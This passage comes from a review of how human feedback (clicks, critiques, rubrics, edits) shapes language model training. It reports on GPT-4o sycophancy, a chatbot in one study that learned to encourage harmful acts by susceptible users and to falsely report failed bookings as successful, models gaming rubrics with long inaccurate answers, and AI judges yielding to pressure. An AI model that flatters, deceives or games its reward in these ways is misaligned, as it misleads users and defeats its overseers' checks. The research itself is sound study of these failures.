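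Adding a new reward signal can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one, even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 2 on the primary signal and 0 on thumbs-up clicks, while a flattering answer scores 1 on the primary signal and 2 on clicks. If clicks get 20% of the weight and the primary signal gets the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 1.6 to 1.2. If clicks get 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.4 to 1.2.

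OpenAI said user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It called this an early assessment and reported no test that removed one change at a time. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) said the problem seemed to stem from the thumbs buttons, a stronger claim than OpenAI made. The two accounts also differ on whether using thumbs data was new. The first describes it as a normal part of training, while the second calls the click-based reward an addition.

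Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and launched it because they seemed to like it. It later called the launch the wrong decision. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other measures, so this one partly repeated the training signal, and a model trained on that signal should do well on it.

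The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when its metrics look good.

### What a click measures

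A thumbs-up shows that one user approved of one answer when they clicked. The user had no other answer to compare it with, and may not have known yet whether the advice worked. Users who don't click leave no record of what they thought.

Suppose 10,000 people receive an honest answer and another 10,000 receive a flattering one. The honest answer satisfies 7,000 people, and 1% of them click thumbs-up, for a total of 70 clicks. The flattering answer satisfies only 5,000 people, but it pleases them so much that 3% of them click. It therefore gets 150 clicks, more than twice as many as the honest answer.

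Paid annotators have to judge every answer they receive, usually with instructions and often with a second answer beside it. They are typically judging somebody else's conversation, so any flattery isn't aimed at them, but they have to guess what the user needed.

### A model that learned to say goodbye

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran the kind of test that OpenAI's accounts lack. They trained three versions of a Meta chatbot that differed only in how much weight users' clicks had in the reward. The click was a heart, which users left on about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart, counting every answer without one as a negative example, although most users had probably just not bothered to click. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

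| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons. The versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said "bye" more often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. When one user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version repeatedly said goodbye.

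These users made no mistake, but the learner treated a heart for the whole conversation as praise for its last message. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. The experiment shows that clicks alone can change a model's personality, but it didn't measure sycophancy, so it doesn't show how much clicks contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

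### Praise in robot teaching

Roboticists had already seen learners exploit praise. In *Teachable robots*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) asked people to use positive or negative feedback to train a simulated robot to bake a cake. People gave more praise than punishment, possibly to encourage the robot, and also used praise to guide its next action.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, showed why this causes trouble for a learner that tries to collect as much praise as it can. Suppose a teacher gives +1 for every step towards a goal and −0.5 for every step away, and the task ends at the goal. A robot one step away can finish and collect 1, or it can step back and forth forever, which is worth

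$$\frac{-0.5 + \gamma}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now. Going back and forth is worth 2.1 when $\gamma = 0.9$, so the robot never finishes, but it is worth nothing when $\gamma = 0.5$, so the robot goes to the goal. Knox and Stone therefore recommended learners that give little weight to future rewards for tasks of this kind.

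Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) found in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that people mostly use praise to tell a learner which action was right, and don't plan for a learner that will try to accumulate praise. The teacher in the example has therefore answered sensibly, and the error comes from the method, which treats praise as a reward to add up.

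### Star ratings on eBay

Some user ratings contain almost no information about quality. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) analysed 148,000 star ratings of 69,412 product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. At least half the titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average scores did not correlate with the users' (−0.05).

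The experts hardly agreed with each other either (0.12, where 0 is chance). Most titles were strings of keywords, which may be hard to rate. Users may also have been reacting to the photograph, the product or their experience of buying it.

Training directly on the star ratings left the translation system at 28.2 BLEU, compared with 28.4 before, and random ratings gave the same result. Training the system to imitate the translated titles, without using the ratings, raised the score to about 34. Keeping only the five-star titles worked no better than keeping a random selection of the same size. The five-point scale can't fully explain why the star ratings didn't help, because the bilingual students' ratings of TED talk translations on such a scale did improve a translation system.

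Clicks on search results proved more useful. When somebody searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated product title, Kreutzer and colleagues assumed the title described what the person wanted, so any words it shared with the search were probably good translations. After they rewarded the system for using such words, a measure of how well titles matched searches rose from 63.2 to 68.1, while BLEU stayed about the same. The shoppers were looking for a product and had no reason to think about the translation, so their clicks didn't depend on whether they were willing or able to judge it.

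### Sycophancy without user clicks

Models were sycophantic well before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the behaviour in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices between answers. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

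In another test, crowdworkers chose between a reply that corrected a misconception and a persuasive reply that endorsed it. They usually chose the correction, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The misconception belonged to an imaginary user and the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up, so those who chose the endorsement were probably persuaded rather than flattered. A model can therefore learn to agree with false claims both from people who like agreement and from people who can't tell that the claims are false.

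Training on these preferences had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Best-of-n selection with the same reward model reduced two of the three forms that Sharma and colleagues measured.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

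| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The recruited annotators for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment showed little or no preference for agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena's voters, who were users judging replies to their own messages, strongly preferred agreement with such claims. Having a second answer to compare evidently didn't prevent this. The voters may have differed because their own behaviour was under discussion, although the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions.

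### Learning which users to flatter

A model usually has no information about the paid annotator judging its answer, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average. Users, however, reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would use such details to win approval. Language models played the users and supplied the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

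In therapy-style conversations, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Susceptible users approved when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while responding appropriately to nearly everyone else.

Suppose encouragement gains one point of reward with a susceptible user and loses one with anybody else. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would lose 0.96 points per conversation on average. One that encouraged only the susceptible 2% would gain 0.02 on average. Training favours this selective encouragement however small the group is, because it loses no reward with other users.

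In another set-up, the chatbot learned to say that a failed booking had succeeded, because users gave their feedback before they could find out. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but started discouraging people from making them. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed none for the chatbot that targeted 2% of users.

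No real people took part in the experiments. The descriptions of susceptible users made them easy to recognise, although the result held when the researchers left out the hints about gullibility. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to identify such users if they exist, but not how many real users would reward a chatbot for harmful encouragement.

### How laboratories have used clicks since

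Meta's later work on character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger gave clicks a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models trained to predict user signals such as thumbs-up clicks were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Users often ignored a clarifying question and clicked on the final answer, so the predicted clicks favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also clicked at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. The ratio of positive to negative clicks differed between activities such as romantic role play and image generation, so a reward model could score an answer by its topic rather than its quality.

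Nie and colleagues took their main reward from trained annotators' comparisons and used predicted clicks only as an extra score when selecting examples for the model to imitate. They wanted to increase engagement, so they had no objection to pleasing users, but they had found that clicks were an unreliable guide even to what pleased users.

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It also tracks whether they come back, which takes longer to measure than a thumbs-up but has a similar weakness, since people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. OpenAI reported that, in early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users.

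## Written critiques and the reasons people give for their choices

Written critiques, unlike a thumbs-up, let annotators explain what was wrong with an answer. Developers train models to write similar critiques, ask a model to revise its output as a critique suggests, show critiques to annotators to help them judge, or have people write criteria that a program turns into a score. Critiques leave out anything the annotator didn't put into words, which a comparison can still reflect.

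### Revising summaries in response to critiques

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues collected critiques of 5,000 machine-written summaries of Reddit posts for *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). For each post, a hired annotator compared two summaries, criticised a third and then wrote their own. The critique had to address the summary's most important shortcoming, such as missing information or a factual error, so leaving out other flaws did not imply that the annotator saw none.

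A language model wrote five revisions in response to each critique and picked the one it judged the best improvement. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the chosen revisions. Evaluators compared the trained model's summaries of 698 new posts with summaries written by people.

| Method | Preferred to the human-written summary |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the original summaries | 22.5% |
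| GPT-3 imitating the original summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 imitating human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 imitating the revisions | 31.3% |
| GPT-3 imitating the revisions, then best-of-64 | 50.8% |

Imitating the revisions worked slightly better than imitating human-written summaries, but the 2.4-point lead could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of 1.7. The human-written summaries were generally better than the revisions, so even a tie would suggest that the revisions were easier for GPT-3 to imitate.

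For the last row, a reward model trained on the annotators' comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries. This figure comes from a separate evaluation, but it suggests that the system learned different things from critiques and comparisons. It may have learned more from comparisons, since best-of-64 selection without critiques also beat every model trained by imitation alone.

The critiques account for only part of the improvement in the revisions. When the researchers asked the model to improve a summary without showing it the critique, evaluators preferred the new version to the original 59.4% of the time. This rose to 63.9% with the critique and 69.1% with the best of five revisions. Those selected revisions addressed the critique's main point only 57.4% of the time, so the method often failed to correct faults that annotators had identified.

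The wording of the critiques also seems to matter. In an earlier study, the researchers wrote the critiques themselves and often spelled out what the revision should contain. A hundred of those critiques were enough to beat the original model, but a hundred of the more varied critiques from hired annotators were not.

Developers can also have a model write the critiques. *Text2Grad* (2025) describes having GPT-4o criticise summaries from Scheurer's dataset and mark at most two good phrases and two poor ones in each. This makes critiques cheap, but they will leave out whatever GPT-4o misses.

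### Helping people find flaws in summaries

Critiques can also improve the judgments that people make in other formats. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to imitate human critiques of summaries. They then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary of a long passage. Half the time, people also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

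With the model's help, people listed about 50% more flaws. They found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted ones, so assistance did not make people much less discriminating. But because they made more criticisms overall, valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and these figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

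With assistance, people's average rating of the model's summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional criticisms concerned minor flaws or missing information, although people also found more serious errors. The lower ratings could be more accurate, or they could reflect a longer list of small complaints. Saunders and colleagues had no correct ratings to compare them with.

The model also appeared to detect flaws that it didn't describe. Saunders and colleagues had it write two answers, then chose between them using either the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw or people's judgements of how serious its written criticisms were. Choosing by the model's estimate gave better answers, and this advantage did not clearly shrink in larger models.

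### Code review by people, by a model and by both

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested critiques of computer code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used these rankings to train a model called CriticGPT with RLHF.

Other contractors from the same pool reviewed code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries.

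For a more natural test, the researchers used mistakes ChatGPT had made. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time, and preferred critiques written by a person with CriticGPT's help to unassisted human ones 60.4% of the time. But the set included only mistakes that an annotator had already caught, so these results provide little evidence about mistakes that people usually miss.

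CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. A critic that makes more claims has more chances to find a real bug, but also more chances to be wrong. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$r + k n$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for the critique, $n$ is the number of passages it criticises, and $k$ sets how much to favour longer critiques. With a higher $k$, critiques caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms. The researchers did not know which balance between the two would give the best training data.

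People who worked with CriticGPT started from its critique, and they often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. The contractors were also biased towards their own work. When their own description of a bug was among the critiques they ranked, they usually rated it higher than independent reviewers did.

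#### Answers that an annotator had called flawless

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers, most of them not involving code, that one annotator had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person checked the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second annotator rated answers that the first had called flawless, without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

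The gap doesn't measure how much reading a critique helps, because CriticGPT had already flagged the first group of answers as suspicious, and they may have contained more mistakes. Some reviewers may also have believed false criticisms, just as Wen's evaluators believed convincing wrong answers.

When McAleese and colleagues tested people's accuracy directly, critiques did not significantly improve it. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. The researchers had generated many solutions to find wrong ones this convincing, and CriticGPT's predecessor couldn't spot the bugs either. They did not test whether a model trained on critique-assisted labels would write better code. Today's models are far better at finding bugs, so the detection rates are out of date, but a more thorough critic can still mislead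 people who can't check its claims.

### What rubrics leave out

A critique applies to one output. A rubric, as *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) defines it, is a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. Developers often write a separate rubric for each prompt, and an AI grader marks each criterion as met or not. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard way to turn these marks into a reward:

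$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

The mark $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight $w_i$ is negative for things the answer should avoid. Rewards below 0 count as 0.

Suppose an annotator writes a rubric for the library summaries that awards 3 points for the vote, 3 for the name of the branch, 1 for the month, 2 for the saving and 1 for the number of staff. The short, accurate summary scores 0.7. The long one scores 1.0 because no criterion covers its false claim about jobs. A 2-point penalty for that claim would still leave the long summary ahead, at 0.8. The penalty would have to exceed 3 points to put the accurate summary first.

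For *PRBench* (2025), finance and legal experts wrote criteria with weights from −10 to 10, and agreed on the validity of the rubrics 93.9% of the time. This agreement supports the criteria they included, but it can't reveal whether they left out an important one.

#### Lists of things to include

The people who wrote the training rubrics in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) mostly described what a good answer should contain and wrote less about what it should avoid. In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid still gets full marks.

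The researchers trained a small Qwen model on people's rubrics for general requests, with an average of about ten criteria per rubric. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, the model's win rate rose from 30.0% to 46.4%. After a correction for length, the win rate went from 28.2% to 28.0%, so the apparent improvement depended on longer answers.

Rezaei and colleagues then added criteria during training. Another model compared recent answers with earlier ones and wrote criteria for differences that the rubric didn't cover. Many of the new criteria concerned evidence or practicality, and one penalised "over-enumeration". The win rate rose to 55.0%, or 30.4% after the correction for length. Proposing criteria from one answer at a time raised the uncorrected rate to only 48.1%. A missing criterion may be easier to notice when two answers differ on it, just as a fact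 missing from one summary is easier to notice when another summary includes it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that two sets of rubrics give far more weight to what an answer includes than to avoiding errors or other faults. The shares are 76.1% and 22.5% in HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, and 90.2% and 8.6% in RubricHub, whose rubrics were generated automatically. A physician can list the symptoms an answer should mention but not every way it might be misleading.

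Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on the RubricHub rubrics for medical questions, using a grader that applied them fairly accurately. AI judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when they didn't. The table shows how the judges' average scores changed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality, judged without a rubric | Before training | After training |
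|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. No person judged these answers. Judges working without a rubric had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes, which favoured the original model to some extent. On HealthBench questions, the overall score fell by only 0.24. This fits with physicians' rubrics being less lopsided, although the study did not train a model on those rubrics.

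Graders added errors of their own. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker grader for the medical questions, three stronger AI judges unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. The weaker grader often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. A better grader reduced these errors, but it could not penalise a fault that the rubric didn't mention.

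#### Missing criteria and missing priorities

Comments on finished work can fill some of the gaps in a rubric. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) started with a five-item rubric for research proposals, covering faults such as missing citations and an unscientific tone. Refining it with experts' inline comments added criteria for organisation, clear wording and synthesis of earlier work. On other expert tasks, refinement mainly helped rubrics cover more of the reference criteria, but in some fields it also added more inappropriate criteria.

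Rubric writers can also list the right criteria but give them the wrong weights. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that 10 of 48 rubrics written by experts put more weight on the less essential criteria. However, GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential by playing all five members of an "expert panel". The human experts who wrote the rubrics may have had good reasons for their weights.

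Some rubrics have no rule for resolving conflicts between criteria. If the library rubric has one criterion for accuracy and another for coverage, it needs a way to choose between the two summaries. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found that AI judges supply their own rule. Simpler judges tended to favour whichever answer met more criteria, though nobody had told them to. Such a judge may agree with a human evaluator, but the rubric doesn't explain its verdict.

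### Explaining a choice they had not made

In the studies discussed so far, a critique is treated as a description of an answer. Developers may also want to know why an annotator preferred one answer, but people cannot always say. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

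Besides its label-swapping experiment, *Aligning to Illusions* includes a test of this problem with annotators. Fifty people recruited through the online platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of those pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

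This method comes from research on "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that someone has switched the option they chose. In the original study, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the switches. Wu's participants failed to report 182 of the 200 switches, or 91%. The table sorts their justifications by the answer each one fitted.

| Justification | Share of the 200 switches | Example |
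|---|---|---|
| Reported the switch | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fitted the answer they had chosen | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen answer contained |
| Fitted the answer they had rejected | 21.0% | Praise for a list of steps that only the rejected answer contained |
| Too vague to fit either | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The 21% are the clearest cases of invented reasons. One participant was shown two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

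The 91% therefore doesn't mean that people made up nine in ten of their reasons. The 34.5% may reflect people remembering why they made their original choice, and the vague justifications could have applied to almost anything. Some people also noticed a switch without objecting. Eleven of the 50 participants reported at least one switch as it happened, but another nine described the trick only in a questionnaire afterwards.

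#### Limits of the switched-answer test

The design made switches easy to miss. The text was unfamiliar, participants had no personal stake in it, and they could no longer see the two answers side by side. The answers in some pairs may also have been quite similar, since Wu required only that they differ by more than a tenth on a measure of how many characters must change to turn one into the other. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected by chance, so many participants may have had only a weak preference to explain. Professional annotators who can see both answers might notice more switches.

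All the evidence comes from one online sample. Each person contributed four of the 200 trials, so the trials are not independent and Wu's 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2% is probably too narrow. Language models sorted the justifications, but Wu checked the initial classifications by hand.

Wu also connects the result to errors in preference labels, but the participants clicked before the switch, so an ordinary annotation system would have recorded their choices correctly. The experiment shows that people will sometimes explain a choice they didn't make, but it provides less evidence about whether the original choice was sound.

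### The same test on AI judges

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, using 200 pairs of answers for each. After a model chose an answer and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other answer and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%.

The models had an advantage over people because their original choice and explanation were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models give their original choice without an explanation, four became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost always objected, probably because they checked the record of their choice.

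Models gave in to pressure far more often than they accepted a false claim about what they had chosen. In another condition, the message described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. Replacing annotators with AI judges would therefore avoid some invented reasons, but a judge that can reject a false claim about its choice may still abandon that choice when someone pushes it to reconsider.

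### Using a reason without trusting its origin

The harm from an invented reason depends on what the learner infers from it. Suppose an annotator picks the short library summary because it is quicker to read. When asked to explain, they look again and write that the long one is wrong about the staff losing their jobs. This criticism is true, so a model can use it to correct the summary, even though it wasn't the reason for the choice. The learner makes an error if it concludes that the annotator cares a great deal about accuracy and predicts their other choices on that basis.

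Some recent reward models write a critique before giving a verdict, and a correct verdict can rest on a false criticism. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) therefore uses human critiques to check the model's critiques. One method it tested compares only the core points and leaves out minor complaints, which are often true, so checking the facts wouldn't remove them. Human critiques are still scarce in such training. *EnGRICH* (2026) used 60,000 pairs of answers with preference labels, but only 12,000 of them also had critiques derived from human ones.

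If researchers judge a model's critique by comparing it with a person's, the model may lose credit for finding a real fault the person missed. Planting bugs partly solves this, since the researchers know each one is real. But people plant the kinds of bugs they can think of and describe. CriticGPT learned to overlook many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, even though ChatGPT made those errors in its own code.

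## Edits that stay close to the draft

A critique describes a fault, but somebody still has to turn the description into better text. An edit gives the model both the old version and the new one. People also produce edits without being asked when they fix AI drafts for their own use. But an editor starts from the draft, and the parts they leave alone also go into the training data.

### One edited sentence, three uses

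Suppose the long library summary ends with "As a result of the aforementioned closure, the twelve staff will lose their jobs." An editor replaces the last three words with "move to the central library" but leaves "aforementioned", a word they would never have chosen. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of learning from such an edit.

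A developer can train the model to imitate the edited sentence. The model then learns the correct fact, but it also learns to write "aforementioned", because it is being trained to reproduce every word.

The developer can instead treat the edit as a comparison that the final sentence won. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy without a reward model by minimising

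$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_0(y' \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)$$

$y$ is the draft, $y'$ is the edited version, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The weight $\lambda$ sets how closely the policy stays to the starting model, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The two sentences are identical up to "will", so the model gives those words the same probability in both, and the probabilities cancel out. DPO therefore neither encourages nor discourages "aforementioned".

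The last option is to use the length of the edit as a penalty and train the model to write drafts that need less editing. This edit replaces three words and adds two, so the penalty is 5, or 0.36 per word of the 14-word draft. Length is a poor guide to how serious an error was. Inserting "not" before "lose" would also have made the sentence true, with a penalty of 1, while rephrasing a harmless sentence could add a penalty of 15.

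### Correcting translations or marking the errors

Marking the wrong words in a draft takes less time than fixing them. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, had ten native German speakers do both with machine translations of English TED talks. Eight studied translation or interpreting, and two studied computational linguistics. Each corrected 100 sentences, marked another 100, and chose between the two methods for 100 more.

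Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it and needed 42 more clicks and keystrokes. The paper's conclusion describes the difference in effort as "several orders of magnitude", which is much larger than the measured difference. When participants could choose, they marked 61.9% of the sentences, although 60% of participants said they generally preferred correcting. Many corrected a sentence when words were missing or in the wrong order, since marks can't show either problem.

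| | Corrections | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (alpha) | 0.542 | 0.201 |
| Average agreement with oneself (alpha) | 0.820 | 0.522 |
| Sentences left unchanged or unmarked | 0.3% | 26.2% |
| BLEU after training (23.9 before) | 24.6 | 24.6 |

The researchers calculated agreement from the share of words each person changed or marked in a sentence. The figures therefore measure how closely people agreed on the amount of error, but not whether they chose the same words.

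People left only three sentences unchanged when correcting, compared with 273 when marking, although the drafts were of similar quality. Some corrections were unnecessary rewrites of good translations. People also missed real errors when correcting. For example, the machine had changed the program name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the corrected version kept the wrong name. Everyone corrected first and marked afterwards, so tiredness may explain some of the unmarked sentences. Practice may also have made marking faster, though probably not five times faster.

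To train on the marks, Kreutzer and colleagues maximised

$$\sum_t \delta_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the word (or piece of a word) at position $t$ in the machine translation, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\delta_t$ is −0.5 for marked words and +0.5 for the rest. Every unmarked word therefore counts as correct, whether or not the annotator checked it.

Training on the marks still worked as well as training on the corrections, as measured by BLEU. Random marks raised the score only to 24.1, so the human marks contained useful information despite the low agreement. A fifth of the corrections, which took about as much effort as all the marks, also raised it only to 24.1. In a small test, three bilingual raters preferred translations from the system trained on corrections to the original system's 49.1% of the time, and preferred the original's 34.7% of the time. For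 the system trained on marks, the figures were 43.0% and 36.4%.

Information about which words were wrong added little. When the researchers replaced the marks with a single score for each sentence, based on the share of its words that were marked, the system still reached 24.5 BLEU.

### Traces of the machine's wording

Professional translators often edit machine output. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked for traces of machine translation in the edited text by comparing it with translations that people had written from scratch. He made six comparisons, using three datasets that covered five translation directions, with English to German in two of the datasets. One of his measures was lexical variety, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words.

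Edited translations had less variety than translations from scratch in all six comparisons, and the difference was significant in five. Unedited machine output had even less. In English-to-German subtitles, variety was 10.9% lower in the machine output than in translations from scratch and 3.9% lower in the edited versions, so editors restored about two-thirds of the missing variety. In five of the six comparisons, the word order of edited translations was also closer to the source language's typical grammatical sequences than that of translations from scratch, but not as close as that of the machine output.

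The draft doesn't explain every difference. Edited translations also had a smaller share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs than translations from scratch, but in English-to-German news their share was even lower than the machine's. Two of the three datasets also had problems. In one, the people translating from scratch had worked from a Czech original while the machine had not. In the other, volunteers translated from scratch while professionals did the editing. Both also used light editing, which leaves more of the draft in place by design. The third dataset, of Chinese-to-English news, used professionals and full editing, yet its edited text lost the most variety (4.8%), so instructions to edit lightly are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

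These traces are a bias, though not necessarily mistakes. Earlier studies that Toral reviews found that edited translations had about as many errors as translations from scratch, or fewer, and consistent wording is useful in technical texts. But if everyone edits drafts from the same system, they all start from the words it uses most, and collecting more edits won't remove the pattern. Shuffling the order of items can turn anchoring in ratings into noise, but shuffling drafts leaves their wording unchanged.

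### Editors who trusted human drafts more

*Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024) tested whether editors treat human and machine drafts differently. Professional linguists edited English-to-German translations of 460 paragraphs. The drafts came from a human translator, GPT-4 and a mid-ranked translation system. A language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, edited the same drafts. Expert raters then marked the errors, which the researchers converted into a penalty for each paragraph.

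| Source of draft | Paragraphs changed by human editors | Penalty before editing | After human editing | After editing by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | 35.4% | 3.79 | 3.53 | 2.76 |
| GPT-4 | 68.3% | 3.30 | 2.98 | 3.36 |
| Mid-ranked system | 87.0% | 6.45 | 3.83 | 4.02 |

Human editors changed GPT-4's drafts almost twice as often as the human translator's, even though GPT-4's were better. On a 100-point measure of shared wording, the edited versions scored 95 when compared with the human drafts, 81 with GPT-4's and 70 with the mid-ranked system's. The human drafts contained plenty to correct. Gemini reduced their major errors by 27.8%, while the human editors reduced them by 2.7%.

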